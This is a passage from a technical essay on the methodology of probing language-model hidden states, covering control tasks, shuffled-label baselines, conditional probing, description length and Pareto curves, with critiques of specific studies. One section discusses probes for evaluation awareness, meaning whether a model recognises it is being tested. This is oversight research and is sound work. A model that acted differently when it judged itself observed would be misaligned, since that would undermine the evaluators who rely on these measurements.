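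The objection to the assumption is sound, but the case for prompting is weaker. Prompting works through GPT-2's own layers, so randomising them disables the method as well as the model it examines. Li and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. On the trained GPT-2, prompting reached 74.48% on random tags, so it can memorise in the setting where researchers would use it. The linear probe also reads only the last layer, while the MLP reads a learned mixture of all twelve, which may account for part of their 21-point gap on the control task.

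A classifier can also have positive selectivity while ignoring its input. The one in the bottom row of the table always chooses the most common tag, yet its selectivity is 6.00, higher than any of the three methods on the random model and higher than the MLPs on ELMo. This is because the most common tag makes up a larger share of the real tags than of the random ones. A selectivity of a few points is meaningful only if the chance levels of the two tasks match, which is why Hewitt and Liang drew their random tags from the real distribution.

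The same dependence on the hidden states could mislead someone comparing an attention probe with a mean-pooled linear probe. Suppose the real task is to predict whether a product review is positive, and the control task gives each product a random label that all its reviews share. The product's name appears once in each review. An attention probe can learn to find the name, while mean pooling averages it with 200 other tokens. Both probes might reach 90% on the real task, but on the control task the attention probe might reach 85% and the linear probe only 60%. The attention probe's selectivity would then be 5 and the linear probe's 30, although both store the labels in value vectors of the same length. The attention probe is better at finding the product's name, but we can't infer from that whether it used names to predict sentiment.

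### What selectivity can still show

Selectivity remains useful for choosing between probes trained on the same hidden states and examples. If two probes predict the real labels equally well but one does much worse on the control task, that probe's score on the real labels is less likely to come from memorisation. This is why the MLP with ten hidden units is preferable to the one with 1,000. When the hidden states differ, as they do between layers or models, differences in selectivity also depend on how easily a probe can identify the recurring item.

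Even on the same hidden states, the control task measures how much a probe can memorise, which doesn't establish how much it memorised on the real task. An MLP that learns 92.8% of random tags may still have used grammatical information to predict the real ones, and its low selectivity doesn't show whether it used that information or memorised the tags.

Even a probe with high selectivity may be computing the property itself. The probe that tags "play" by looking at the previous word would do well on real tags, but its rule wouldn't help with random ones, so its selectivity would be high even if the model had only stored neighbouring words. Barez and colleagues, who list control-task baselines first among their standards for probing, say high selectivity indicates that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. That claim is too strong if "encode" means that the model has worked the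 property out. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue more cautiously that weak probes and strong baselines help to estimate how hard a task is to learn, but can't support conclusions about the kind of linguistic structure in the hidden states.

Analysing a probe's errors can sometimes give a hint of computation that selectivity misses. Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the less expressive linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. They suspect that the MLP detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them using a rule of its own, though they didn't test this explanation.

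A control task can detect memorisation only if items from the training set recur in the test set. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, some probes predicted statistics of short word sequences, and no sequence appeared in both sets. The control probes could not predict random values for sequences they had never seen, and scored below zero because they did worse than always guessing the average. Selectivity, the real probe's score minus the control probe's, was therefore higher than the real probe's score. Subtracting the control score made the result look better without testing for memorisation, and it would have been clearer to leave it out, as Datta and colleagues did.

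Most labels for whole texts have the same problem, because a conversation or question usually occurs only once in a dataset. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) describes assigning a random answer letter to each benchmark question as a control task, but this is a shuffled-label test because the questions don't recur.

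## What shuffled labels show for probes that read whole sequences

*Reasoning Theater* also trained an identical attention probe on random answer letters. At its best layer, this probe scored 28.24%, about chance, compared with 87.98% for the probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's real answers. The paper concludes that its probes are "reading out information rather than performing separate extra computation". The result doesn't support that conclusion, because a probe that computed the answer itself would also score at chance on random letters.

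### Why every probe fails on new questions

Suppose the researchers draw a random letter $Y$ for each question, without regard to its content, and test the probe on questions it has not seen. Let $f(R)$ be the letter the probe chooses from the hidden states $R$ of a test question. Neither the hidden states nor the training data contain any information about $Y$, so

$$P\big(f(R) = Y\big) = \sum_{k} P\big(f(R)=k\big)\,P(Y=k) \le \max_k P(Y=k)$$

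With four equally likely letters, the expected accuracy is exactly 25% for a probe of any size. If one letter makes up 28% of the labels, a probe can reach 28% by always choosing it. The researchers give chance as 28% elsewhere in the paper. With 528 test questions, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so 28.24% is what we would expect from guessing.

A probe could contain copies of all DeepSeek-R1's later layers and read the hidden states of an early one. Trained on the real answers, it could score very well by computing each answer the way the model does. Trained on random letters, it would score about 25% on new questions, because the letters have nothing to do with the questions. A probe that only read an answer already present in the hidden states would get the same two scores.

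Han and colleagues' results on questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong are better evidence that such probes don't solve the questions themselves, though a probe could still have inferred the model's answer from hints in the reasoning.

### Which errors the test can catch

Random labels can reveal some mistakes in how researchers split the data. *Reasoning Theater* trained its probes on prefixes of responses. If researchers randomly assigned individual prefixes, rather than whole questions, to the training and test sets, prefixes of the same response would end up in both. A probe could then memorise a question's random letter from one prefix and recognise the question in another. Held-out accuracy well above the 25% expected by chance would reveal the overlap.

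Shuffled labels can reveal overlap between the training and test sets only if each question keeps the same random letter in both. If every prefix had its own random letter, memorising one would not help with the next. If the researchers randomised only the training letters and scored the probe against the model's real answers, a memorised letter would be wrong about three times in four, even on a question that appeared in both sets. The paper says the control probe could not predict "the model's final answer", which suggests the researchers scored it this way. In that case, the control probe's 28.24% accuracy doesn't rule out overlap. The real probe's success on GPQA-Diamond, a separate benchmark, is better evidence that overlap doesn't explain its accuracy.

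Training on random labels also can't show whether a probe is reading the real answer from the text. If a prefix includes the line in which the model states its choice, a probe trained on real answers can score well by reading that letter. A probe trained on random letters still scores at chance, because the stated letter doesn't predict the random one.

### Linear probes can memorise too

How much a linear probe can memorise depends on the number of training examples and the width of the hidden states. Yet researchers often defend linear probes as too weak to learn a task. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for example, describe them as so simple that they read what a hidden state encodes rather than learn the task.

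Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each with one hidden state $x_i$ of width $d$ and an arbitrary label $t_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. To fit every label exactly, the probe needs weights $w$ that satisfy

$$w^\top x_i = t_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

This is a system of $n$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns. If the hidden states are in general position, meaning they have no coincidental linear dependencies, the system has a solution for any labels as long as $n \le d$. A linear probe can therefore memorise any labelling of up to $d$ examples. The same argument applies to four letters, since each letter has its own set of weights.

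The probe can often memorise more than that, because it only needs to put each example on the correct side of the boundary. By Cover's theorem, a random yes-or-no labelling of $2d$ points in general position has a 50% chance of being linearly separable. A mean-pooled linear probe is a special case of an attention probe, so an attention probe can memorise at least as much.

*Cosine Misleads* trained linear probes on hidden states with 2,048 entries, using a benchmark of 191 questions. Five-fold cross-validation left about 153 questions for training, so the probes could memorise any assignment of letters to those questions.

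DeepSeek-R1 has hidden states of width 7,168, and *Reasoning Theater* had at most 4,752 MMLU questions for training. The random prefixes make memorisation harder, because the same question appears with different amounts of reasoning. But an attention probe could put most of its weight on the prompt's last token. In a causal model, that token's hidden state doesn't change as the reasoning continues, so every prefix that contains the whole prompt would give the probe the same vector to memorise.

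To measure how much a probe can memorise, researchers can record its training accuracy on shuffled labels, using the same optimiser, number of epochs and weight decay as for the real labels. For two equally likely labels, this accuracy is directly related to the Rademacher complexity in Xu and colleagues' bound. If the best probe in the family has an average training accuracy of $a$ on random labels, then for yes-or-no predictions

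$$\mathfrak{R} = 2a - 1$$

A family of probes that can memorise every labelling has $a = 1$ and a complexity of 1. A family whose best training accuracy on random labels is 60% has a complexity of 0.2. Both have a held-out accuracy of 50% on random labels. A trained probe may not find the best fit, so its training accuracy can underestimate the family's capacity.

A probe that reaches high training accuracy on shuffled labels can memorise answers, but memorised answers don't help with new, unrelated questions, so memorisation can't explain a high held-out score on real labels. The high accuracy on shuffled labels still undermines the claim that the probe was too weak to learn anything beyond what the model had already made readable.

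### How recent studies randomise labels

Control labels can detect memorisation only if the same arbitrary assignment applies in training and testing:

| Control labels | What could raise held-out performance above chance | What the control would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One random label per text, used in both sets | Copies of training texts in the test set | Computation by the probe |
| Shuffled training labels, real test labels | Errors in scoring, or a metric that rewards guessing the common class | Computation, and even memorised copies of texts |
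| Real labels shuffled among hidden states at the same position | Using position to estimate how common each label is | Other correlates, such as easy questions |
| One random label per position, used in both sets | Identifying the position and memorising its label | Computation unrelated to position |

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) studied language models that answer from retrieved documents. They trained logistic regression on the last prompt token to predict whether the documents contained one answer, no answer or conflicting answers. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models. After they shuffled the labels, it averaged 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Guessing among the three labels on their 1,435 test examples would give an accuracy of about 0.333, with a standard error of 0.012.

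Huq and colleagues say the drop indicates that performance depends on meaningful labels rather than on the classifier "simply separating arbitrary classes". The drop does show that the classifier can learn a relationship between the hidden states and the real labels. But it could also have separated arbitrary classes perfectly in training and still scored 0.332 on new questions. The researchers would need its training accuracy to check whether it did.

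Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) interpret their control more cautiously in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They probed five models for properties that affect how people assign blame in a story, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent harm. The probes read the hidden state from which the model predicts its verdict. For the control, the researchers shuffled the training labels but kept the real test labels. They say this tests whether performance depends on the match between labels and hidden states, rather than on label balance or the fitting procedure alone.

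The control stayed near 50% balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, while the real probes approached 90% for intention and obligation in the larger models. This control could not detect whether the probes had memorised stories, which was a risk because the researchers built many of the stories from only 11 templates. Their data split addresses that risk better, because they divided these templated stories into eight types of event and tested each probe on a type missing from its training data.

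*Cosine Misleads* assigned a random letter to each question in V\*Bench, a benchmark for finding details in images. The researchers probed five versions of a vision-language model at the hidden state from which the model produces its answer and at a vector that the model feeds back to itself as an intermediate step. They report that accuracy on the real labels exceeded accuracy on the random letters by more than 25 points at the answer state and by less than 10 points at the feedback vector. They say that a probe can beat chance on the random letters only because of its capacity.

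With 191 different questions, however, capacity can't raise the expected held-out accuracy above chance. For one version of the model, the real accuracy at the feedback vector was 41.9%, and the control came within 10 points of that, so it scored above 31.9%. This isn't a sign that the probe had more capacity there. Random variation could explain it, since the standard error is about 3 points and the random letters may have come out unevenly.

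The real letters were also unevenly distributed, with A correct for 71 of the 191 questions. A classifier that always answered A would score 37.2% on the real labels and about 25% on the random ones, a 12-point difference that doesn't depend on any hidden state. Shuffling the real letters would have avoided this problem by keeping their frequencies. All five probes scored well above 37.2% at the answer state, but four of them scored below 37.2% at the feedback vector, which supports the paper's claim that the feedback vector contains little readable information about the answer.

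Mehrafarin and Konstas come closest to a proper control task, because positions in the reasoning recur across questions. On average, position explained little of their probes' success at identifying hidden states that recover the correct answer, but its contribution varied by task. For Llama, position was much more informative on multistep arithmetic than on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The probe trained on labels shuffled within positions had an AUROC of 0.699 on multistep arithmetic and 0.574 on GSM8K, compared with 0.879 and 0.773 for the real probe.

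The real probe beat the within-position control in all 50 combinations of model and task, but sometimes only barely. For Qwen on causal judgement, it scored 0.524, above the within-position control (0.482) but below the control with one fixed label per position (0.545). These scores give little evidence that the probe could identify the relevant hidden states.

Llama's average score on fixed position labels is likely low because a single hidden state reveals its position only roughly, so the probe can't tell neighbouring positions apart. Limited capacity probably isn't the reason, since the researchers capped the reasoning at 400 tokens, leaving at most 400 labels to memorise, and Llama's hidden states have 4,096 entries.

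### Designing a control task for a sequence probe

A control task for a sequence probe needs something that recurs across texts, as words do in part-of-speech tagging. MMLU's 57 subject areas could work. Suppose a researcher gives each subject a random letter, so every astronomy question is labeled C and every law question is labeled A. The researcher then trains the same attention probe on the same prefixes and tests it on new questions from the same subjects. With 4,752 training questions and 528 test questions, each subject would have about 83 for training and 9 for testing.

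Computing these letters would not help the model, so to predict them the probe has to recognise the subject and memorise its letter. The researcher should choose the letters so that their frequencies match those of the real answers. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with several random assignments, because a single one might give most of the sciences the same letter, which would make the task easier.

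If the probe scored 90% on the control task, that would show it can find recurring information in a long text and memorise arbitrary labels for it. It wouldn't show that the probe's accuracy on real answers came from memorising subjects, because a question's subject may be a poor guide to which letter is correct. The researcher could check this by always predicting the letter that the model chose most often for that subject in the training data. If this rule scored 30%, memorising subjects could explain only a small part of the probe's real accuracy.

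If the probe instead scored 28% on the control task, memorising subjects probably wouldn't explain its accuracy on the real labels. But the researcher should first check its training accuracy on the control. If that were also near chance, the probe might have failed to train, as some attention probes do at low learning rates. Any comparison with a mean-pooled linear probe should report both training and held-out accuracy on the control.

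Text length needs its own control. Because extra tokens dilute a single high-scoring one, a mean-pooled or attention probe's output can vary with text length even if no hidden state encodes it. If longer reasoning is more often wrong, a probe could predict correctness from length. To measure the effect, researchers could group texts by length and shuffle the real labels within each group, much as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with positions.

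None of these controls measures whether a probe can combine evidence from different parts of a text. To measure that, the control label has to depend on such a combination. For example, a researcher could choose 200 common words, randomly give each a score of +1 or −1, and label a text "yes" if the scores of its words add up to more than zero. The scores would stay the same in training and testing, but the texts would be different. A probe could learn to recognise the words and add up their scores, although nothing in the model's training would have taught it to calculate the total.

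A high score on new texts would show that the total is recoverable, but the last token's hidden state might already contain a rough summary of which words appeared. To check, the researcher should train a linear probe on that hidden state alone. If it scored near chance while the attention probe scored 95%, the attention probe would probably be doing the adding itself. The attention probe might then also predict a model's answer by adding up hints in the reasoning before the model had combined them. A low score from the attention probe would be less informative, because real hints about an answer may be easier to learn than 200 arbitrary votes.

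## Baselines that change the input, and measures that charge for complexity

Besides shuffling the labels, researchers can keep the labels and the probe the same and change the probe's input. If the probe does almost as well on vectors that the trained model's layers didn't produce, its original score is weak evidence about those layers.

### Four substitutes for the hidden states

| What the probe reads | What it can still use | What a better score on the real hidden states suggests |
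|---|---|---|
| A new random vector for each token | How common each label is | The hidden states have some relationship to the labels |
| Hidden states of an untrained model | Words, plus context mixed in by random weights | Training made the property easier to extract |
| The model's embeddings | Which words occur | The layers above the embeddings made the property easier to extract |
| The text, through a separate classifier | Whatever that classifier can compute from the words | The text doesn't give the label away to a classifier of that kind |

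In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained a bilinear probe to predict how two nouns are related, for example whether one names a broader category, as "bird" does for "robin". They subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors from each of their main results. No word in the test set appeared in training, so this baseline probe could learn only how common each relation was.

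After the subtraction, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.16 for fastText. The fastText vectors, which ignore context, therefore reached two thirds of Llama's score. On antonyms, fastText scored slightly higher than Llama, at 0.16 against 0.15. Subtracting a random-vector score removes the benefit of guessing common labels, but it leaves in everything that vocabulary alone can predict. It also lowers the maximum score, so if the random-vector probe scores 0.3 on a relation, a perfect probe gets only 0.7.

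An untrained model is a more demanding baseline, because its random weights still mix information from neighbouring words into each hidden state, so a probe can use some context. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared probes on trained and untrained models. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), the probes did surprisingly well on the untrained models, and a clear difference appeared only when the probes were given less training data.

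Voita and Titov ran their own comparison on ELMo. They kept its trained word embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without shrinking them. They used Tenney and colleagues' probe, which pools marked words with learned attention weights. These are its accuracies on the embeddings and on the first layer above them:

| Task | Embeddings | Untrained layer | Trained layer |
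|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Meaning relation between two words | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% |

For grammatical relations, the trained layer beat the embeddings by 13.1 points, but the untrained layer also beat them by 9.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the probe some context, and only 3.7 points came from what ELMo had learned to do with it. For types of phrase, the untrained layer's random mixing of context added 1.7 points and training added another 8.8. A study that used only the embedding baseline would have overstated the effect of ELMo's training on grammatical relations, but would have been about right for types of phrase.

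### The same attention probe on the embeddings

For an attention probe, the strictest of the four baselines is usually the same probe trained on the embeddings. Like the real probe, it can read every token and learn which ones to weight, but each of its input vectors identifies only one token. A different kind of text classifier would differ from the attention probe in both input and design.

The formula for the probe's output shows what this baseline can compute. If word $w$ occurs $n_w$ times and has the embedding $e_w$, a one-head probe without a position bias outputs

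$$f = \frac{\sum_w n_w \exp(q^\top e_w)\; v^\top e_w}{\sum_w n_w \exp(q^\top e_w)}$$

Unless the model adds position information to its embeddings, the output of an attention probe on those embeddings depends on which words occur and how often, but not on their order. The probe gives the same output for "A is wrong, so B" and "B is wrong, so A", whatever its query and value vectors are. If the same kind of probe on layer 20 can distinguish them, the model's layers must already have combined some of the words.

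The real probe could still compute part of the answer itself. The hidden states of an early layer may already carry local context, such as which option the word "wrong" refers to. An attention probe could add up this local information even if the model never does. Training the same probe on the embeddings and on several early layers shows how accurate it can be with local context alone.

The embedding baseline is also useful for comparing an attention probe with a mean-pooled linear probe. Suppose the two probes have these accuracies:

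| Probe | Embeddings | Layer 20 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Attention | 75% | 90% | 15 points |

The attention probe leads by 10 points at layer 20, but it already led by 15 points on the embeddings. It is better at finding informative words, but these results are no evidence that it recovers more of what the model computed. If both probes had scored 60% on the embeddings, the lead at layer 20 would depend on something the layers had added.

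### When the text gives the label away

A classifier trained on the text can reveal a flaw in the dataset before anyone trains a probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each probe's direction is the average hidden state on prompts that announce an evaluation minus the average on prompts that read as ordinary use. Researchers then measure how well this direction separates 400 other prompts, labelled as testing or deployment.

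Noël trained a simple classifier on the words in those 400 prompts, ignoring their order. It separated testing prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts, compared with 0.515 after he shuffled the labels and 0.595 using length alone. The testing prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts were real user requests, so words such as "choice" and "message" predicted the label. A high probe score on this set is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises tests. Noël points out that it would be unfair to conclude that the text classifier beats the probe, because the classifier was trained on labels from this set and the probe wasn't. That objection wouldn't apply to an attention probe trained on the same examples.

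He also built directions with no consistent meaning by randomly swapping the two sides of each contrasting pair before averaging. Across four models and two prompt formats, these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Each score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer, so even a meaningless direction has many chances to score well. The prompt format also changed which models clearly beat their baselines (one model with one format, two different models with the other), so a baseline is informative only if it uses the same format and layer selection as the probe.

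A text classifier can also be too strong to be a useful baseline. A large language model that reads a multiple-choice question may predict another model's answer by solving the question. Its success would show that the answer follows from the text, but so does the output of every deterministic computation on the text. The text monitor in *Reasoning Theater* has the opposite limitation, because it had no labelled examples to learn from.

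### Conditional probing

The simplest way to use a baseline is to subtract its score from the probe's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can mislead when the baseline and the hidden states contain different parts of the answer.

Suppose a yes-or-no label is equally often "yes" and "no". The word's embedding determines the label in 80% of cases, and only the hidden state determines it in the other 20%. The embedding and the hidden state each have a feature that is +1 for "yes", −1 for "no" and 0 when they don't determine the label. A linear probe can extract 0.8 bits from the embedding and 0.2 bits from the hidden state, so subtracting the embedding's score from the hidden state's gives −0.6 bits. This negative score makes the hidden state look worse than useless, although it determines the label in every case where the embedding doesn't.

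Conditional probing gives the probe the baseline $B$ and the hidden states $R$ together, then subtracts what it can extract from the baseline alone. In terms of extractable information, this is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

In the example, the probe extracts 1 bit from the embedding and hidden state together and 0.8 bits from the embedding alone, so the hidden state adds 0.2 bits. To estimate this gain, researchers train one probe on the two vectors joined end to end and another on the embedding joined to a vector of zeros. They then subtract the first probe's held-out loss from the second's.

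Hewitt and colleagues used this method to compare ELMo's two layers on parts of speech, where selectivity had been higher for the second. When the embedding baseline was simply subtracted, linear probes extracted 0.20 bits from the first layer and 0.16 from the second. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still added slightly more, but half of its lead had come from information already in the embeddings.

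In RoBERTa, subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's suggested that part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information missing from the embeddings lasted into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, both methods gave the same pattern across layers, so conditional probing matters most when the word itself largely determines the label.

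An attention probe could use the same method by joining each token's embedding to its hidden state before computing the query scores and votes. The second probe would read the embeddings joined to zeros. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes throughout, with mean pooling for sentiment, so their results don't compare pooling rules. That comparison would require a separate pair of scores for each kind of probe. Joining the vectors doubles the number of weights. An attention probe that trains badly on the wider input could give a negative result, even though the best probe could ignore the hidden states.

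Conditional probing subtracts what the same kind of probe could already get from the baseline, but not what the probe computes from the hidden states. If a layer only copies the previous word into each hidden state, the method still attributes to the layer anything the probe computes from the current and previous words together.

### Subtraction adds noise

Both scores in a subtraction are estimates. If their standard errors are $s_1$ and $s_2$ and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of

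$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$$

If two probes' scores are each uncertain by 2 points, their difference is uncertain by 2.8 points. Testing both probes on the same texts usually reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) found that this noise could change a conclusion. He tried to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark during training by probing for differences between the benchmark's questions and comparable ones. Since the two sets differ as text, he estimated at each layer how easily a probe could separate them by surface features, and corrected for it. The correction was often large. For one pair of sets, split by date, the baseline accuracy varied by 29.1 points across layers.

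When Braun repeated the estimate with different random splits of the data, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the distribution he used to test for significance. Including the uncertainty in the correction raised the p-value of his only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. His method is more elaborate than subtracting one accuracy from another, but the same problem would affect an attention probe whose baseline comes from a single training run. Researchers should retrain both the probe and its baseline several times.

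### Where the answer becomes readable

*Reasoning Theater* trained a separate attention probe on every layer, which is close to an embedding baseline. Every probe could read all the tokens so far, so the layers differed in how much the model had processed the text. In DeepSeek-R1, the probes could predict the final answer from layers 20 to 60, with a sharp change at about layer 20.

The probe's failure at layer 5 is better evidence than the random-letter control that the probe doesn't compute the answer from the input. If it could work out the answer from the words and their local context, it should have succeeded there too. The successful probes were also well above chance while the model was still processing the question, before it had written any reasoning that could contain hints. Answering MMLU questions takes knowledge of 57 subjects. A one-head probe on DeepSeek-R1 is unlikely to contain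 that knowledge, because it has about 36,000 parameters and was trained on fewer than 5,000 questions.

The inference depends on the early probes having trained properly. Hidden states usually grow with depth because each layer adds its output to them. A learning rate that works at layer 32 may therefore be too low for the smaller vectors at layer 5. The published settings normalise the hidden states for GPT-OSS but not for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also chose the learning rate by the accuracy of the best layer, so that rate may not have suited the other layers. Normalising the DeepSeek-R1 hidden states and tuning a few early layers separately would test whether the change at layer 20 is real.

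In GPT-OSS, the inference is weaker because probes on the first few layers also predicted the answer "with some success". Probes worked on the last three quarters of the layers according to the main text, or the last two thirds according to a figure caption. The early success may come from words in the reasoning that give the answer away with little processing by the model. The early layers may also carry enough local context for the probe to infer the answer. To measure how much this matters, researchers could subtract the embedding probe's accuracy from the later layers' accuracy at each point in the response. A high embedding score only near the end would suggest that the probe was detecting a conclusion already written in the text.

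It is also unclear why probes on GPT-OSS worked at early and later layers but not in between. At the intermediate layers, individual words may have become harder for the probe to identify before an answer has become readable. Some probes may also have failed to train, as many did on the 14-billion-parameter model. Training probes from several random starts at each layer would help to distinguish these explanations.

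Even if there is a real change at layer 20, the probe might still do some of the work itself. Suppose the hidden state at each of the four options records the option's letter and how plausible it is, but the model hasn't yet compared the options. An attention probe can use plausibility as the query score and the letter as the vote. The softmax then gives most of the weight to the most plausible option, and the probe outputs its letter. The model would have done the harder work of judging each option, but the probe would have made the final choice. The layer results make it unlikely that the probe starts from the raw text, but they can't show how much of the answer the model had already worked out.

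### Description length: charging for the effort of learning

The baselines so far compare final scores, while description length also accounts for how hard those scores were to reach. Voita and Titov describe probing as sending labels. Alice has the hidden states and their labels, but Bob has only the hidden states. Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible, and a good probe lets her send fewer.

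If both already had a trained probe, sending a label to which it gives probability $p$ would cost $-\log_2 p$ bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the cost must include what it takes to give him one. The online code does this without sending any weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting values and the training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
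3. Both train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next block.
4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the following block. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

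A probe that learns from few examples starts saving bits early, so it has a shorter code than one that reaches the same accuracy slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 texts with four possible labels. Without a probe, each label costs 2 bits, or 2,000 bits in total. A linear and an attention probe might need the following:

| Labels sent | Linear, bits per label | Linear, bits | Attention, bits per label | Attention, bits |
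|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | 2.0 | 250 | 2.0 | 250 |
| 126–250 | 1.2 | 150 | 1.8 | 225 |
| 251–500 | 0.8 | 200 | 1.0 | 250 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.6 | 300 | 0.4 | 200 |
| Total | | 900 | | 925 |

The attention probe has the longer code because it learned more slowly, even though it ends with the lower loss. If each of another 1,000 labels takes 0.55 bits to encode with the linear probe and 0.3 with the attention probe, the totals become 1,450 and 1,225 bits, and the attention probe now has the shorter code. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the probes and hidden states.

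Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It treats each weight as uncertain, and weights that can vary a lot without harming the predictions need fewer bits. The variational code gave similar results to the online code, which is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe on increasing amounts of data.

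Their main experiment compared real part-of-speech tags with the random tags of a control task, using ELMo and an MLP with two hidden layers:

| Hidden states | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

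On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits. The probe could memorise a tag for every word, but this required far more examples than learning the patterns in the real tags.

Code length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the details of the experiment. In eight of ten versions of the probe, accuracy on the embeddings was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. With real tags, the ranking of ELMo's two layers by accuracy changed between random starts, but their code lengths remained clearly different. In the comparison with untrained weights, the trained first layer was only 2.1 points more accurate on parts of speech, but its code length was 192 kilobits, compared with 294 for the untrained layer.

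A short code still doesn't show that the model computed the property. The rule that "play" is a noun after "the" is easy to learn, so a probe that applies the rule itself can have a short code. Code length on random tags also depends on how easily the probe can identify each word, which probably explains why that length more than doubled between ELMo's embeddings and its second layer.

Using code length doesn't fix the shuffled-label test either. If every text has its own random label, a long code is guaranteed, as is chance accuracy.

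To compare attention and linear probes by description length, researchers would encode the same labels in the same blocks with each probe and average the code lengths over several data orders and random initialisations. In an experiment like *Reasoning Theater*, all prefixes of a question would have to stay in the same block, or memorised answers would shorten the code. The first blocks would also need to hold a larger share of the data than Voita and Titov's, which started at 0.1% of about 950,000 labelled words. The same share of 4,752 questions is only about five.

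Voita and Titov measured code lengths for probes that pool with attention, but they compared different hidden states rather than different pooling rules. EleutherAI, McKenzie and colleagues, and Kramár and colleagues compared attention with linear probes by accuracy, AUROC and error rates. Those scores don't include the bits needed to learn the query, which could be many given how badly attention probes sometimes do with few positive examples. Hewitt and colleagues suggest combining description length with conditional probing, which would measure how many bits the hidden states save when Bob already has the embeddings.

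### Accuracy–complexity curves

Description length combines fit and complexity in one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that this number depends on what researchers assume in advance about the probe's weights, so researchers could favour one probe by choosing a convenient assumption. This objection applies most directly to the variational code, although the online code also depends on the training procedure and how the data is divided into blocks.

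"Pareto Probing" plots probes' accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The area under the curve gives a single score, but the paper recommends always showing the curve as well.

"Pareto Probing" measures a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Neither measure works for comparing a linear probe with an attention probe, because the attention probe's query vector affects the output differently from a weight matrix. The paper also measures complexity by a probe's training accuracy on shuffled labels, which applies to any design. A stricter version also shuffles the words, so that the probe can't use the structure of real sentences to memorise their labels.

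Probes need to be judged on both accuracy and complexity. When Pimentel and colleagues looked only at very simple probes, vectors that merely identify each word appeared to contain more grammar than BERT's hidden states, and so did random vectors. The simplest probes could use little more than the word's identity, which those vectors make very easy to read. Choosing probes only by accuracy turns probing into a competition to build the best tagger. Pimentel and colleagues also found that predicting parts of speech was too easy a task to show what BERT adds. When the probe had to predict whole dependency trees, BERT did much better than context-free vectors.

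A comparison of attention and linear probes could vary the weight decay of each probe and train every version twice. One run would use real labels and record held-out accuracy, and the other would use shuffled labels and record training accuracy. For a yes-or-no label, the results might look like this:

| Probe | Training accuracy, shuffled labels | Held-out accuracy, real labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, strong weight decay | 60% | 78% |
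| Linear, weak weight decay | 80% | 82% |
| Attention, strong weight decay | 65% | 84% |
| Attention, weak weight decay | 95% | 86% |

The attention probe with strong weight decay is both simpler and more accurate than the linear probe with weak weight decay, so a greater capacity to memorise can't explain its lead. When both probes have weak weight decay, the attention probe leads by 4 points but can also memorise much more. From that comparison alone, researchers couldn't have told whether memorisation explained the lead.

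The curve is informative only if the probes differ in how much they can memorise. With few training texts and no regularisation, they could all reach 100% on shuffled labels. More texts or stronger weight decay would spread out their scores.

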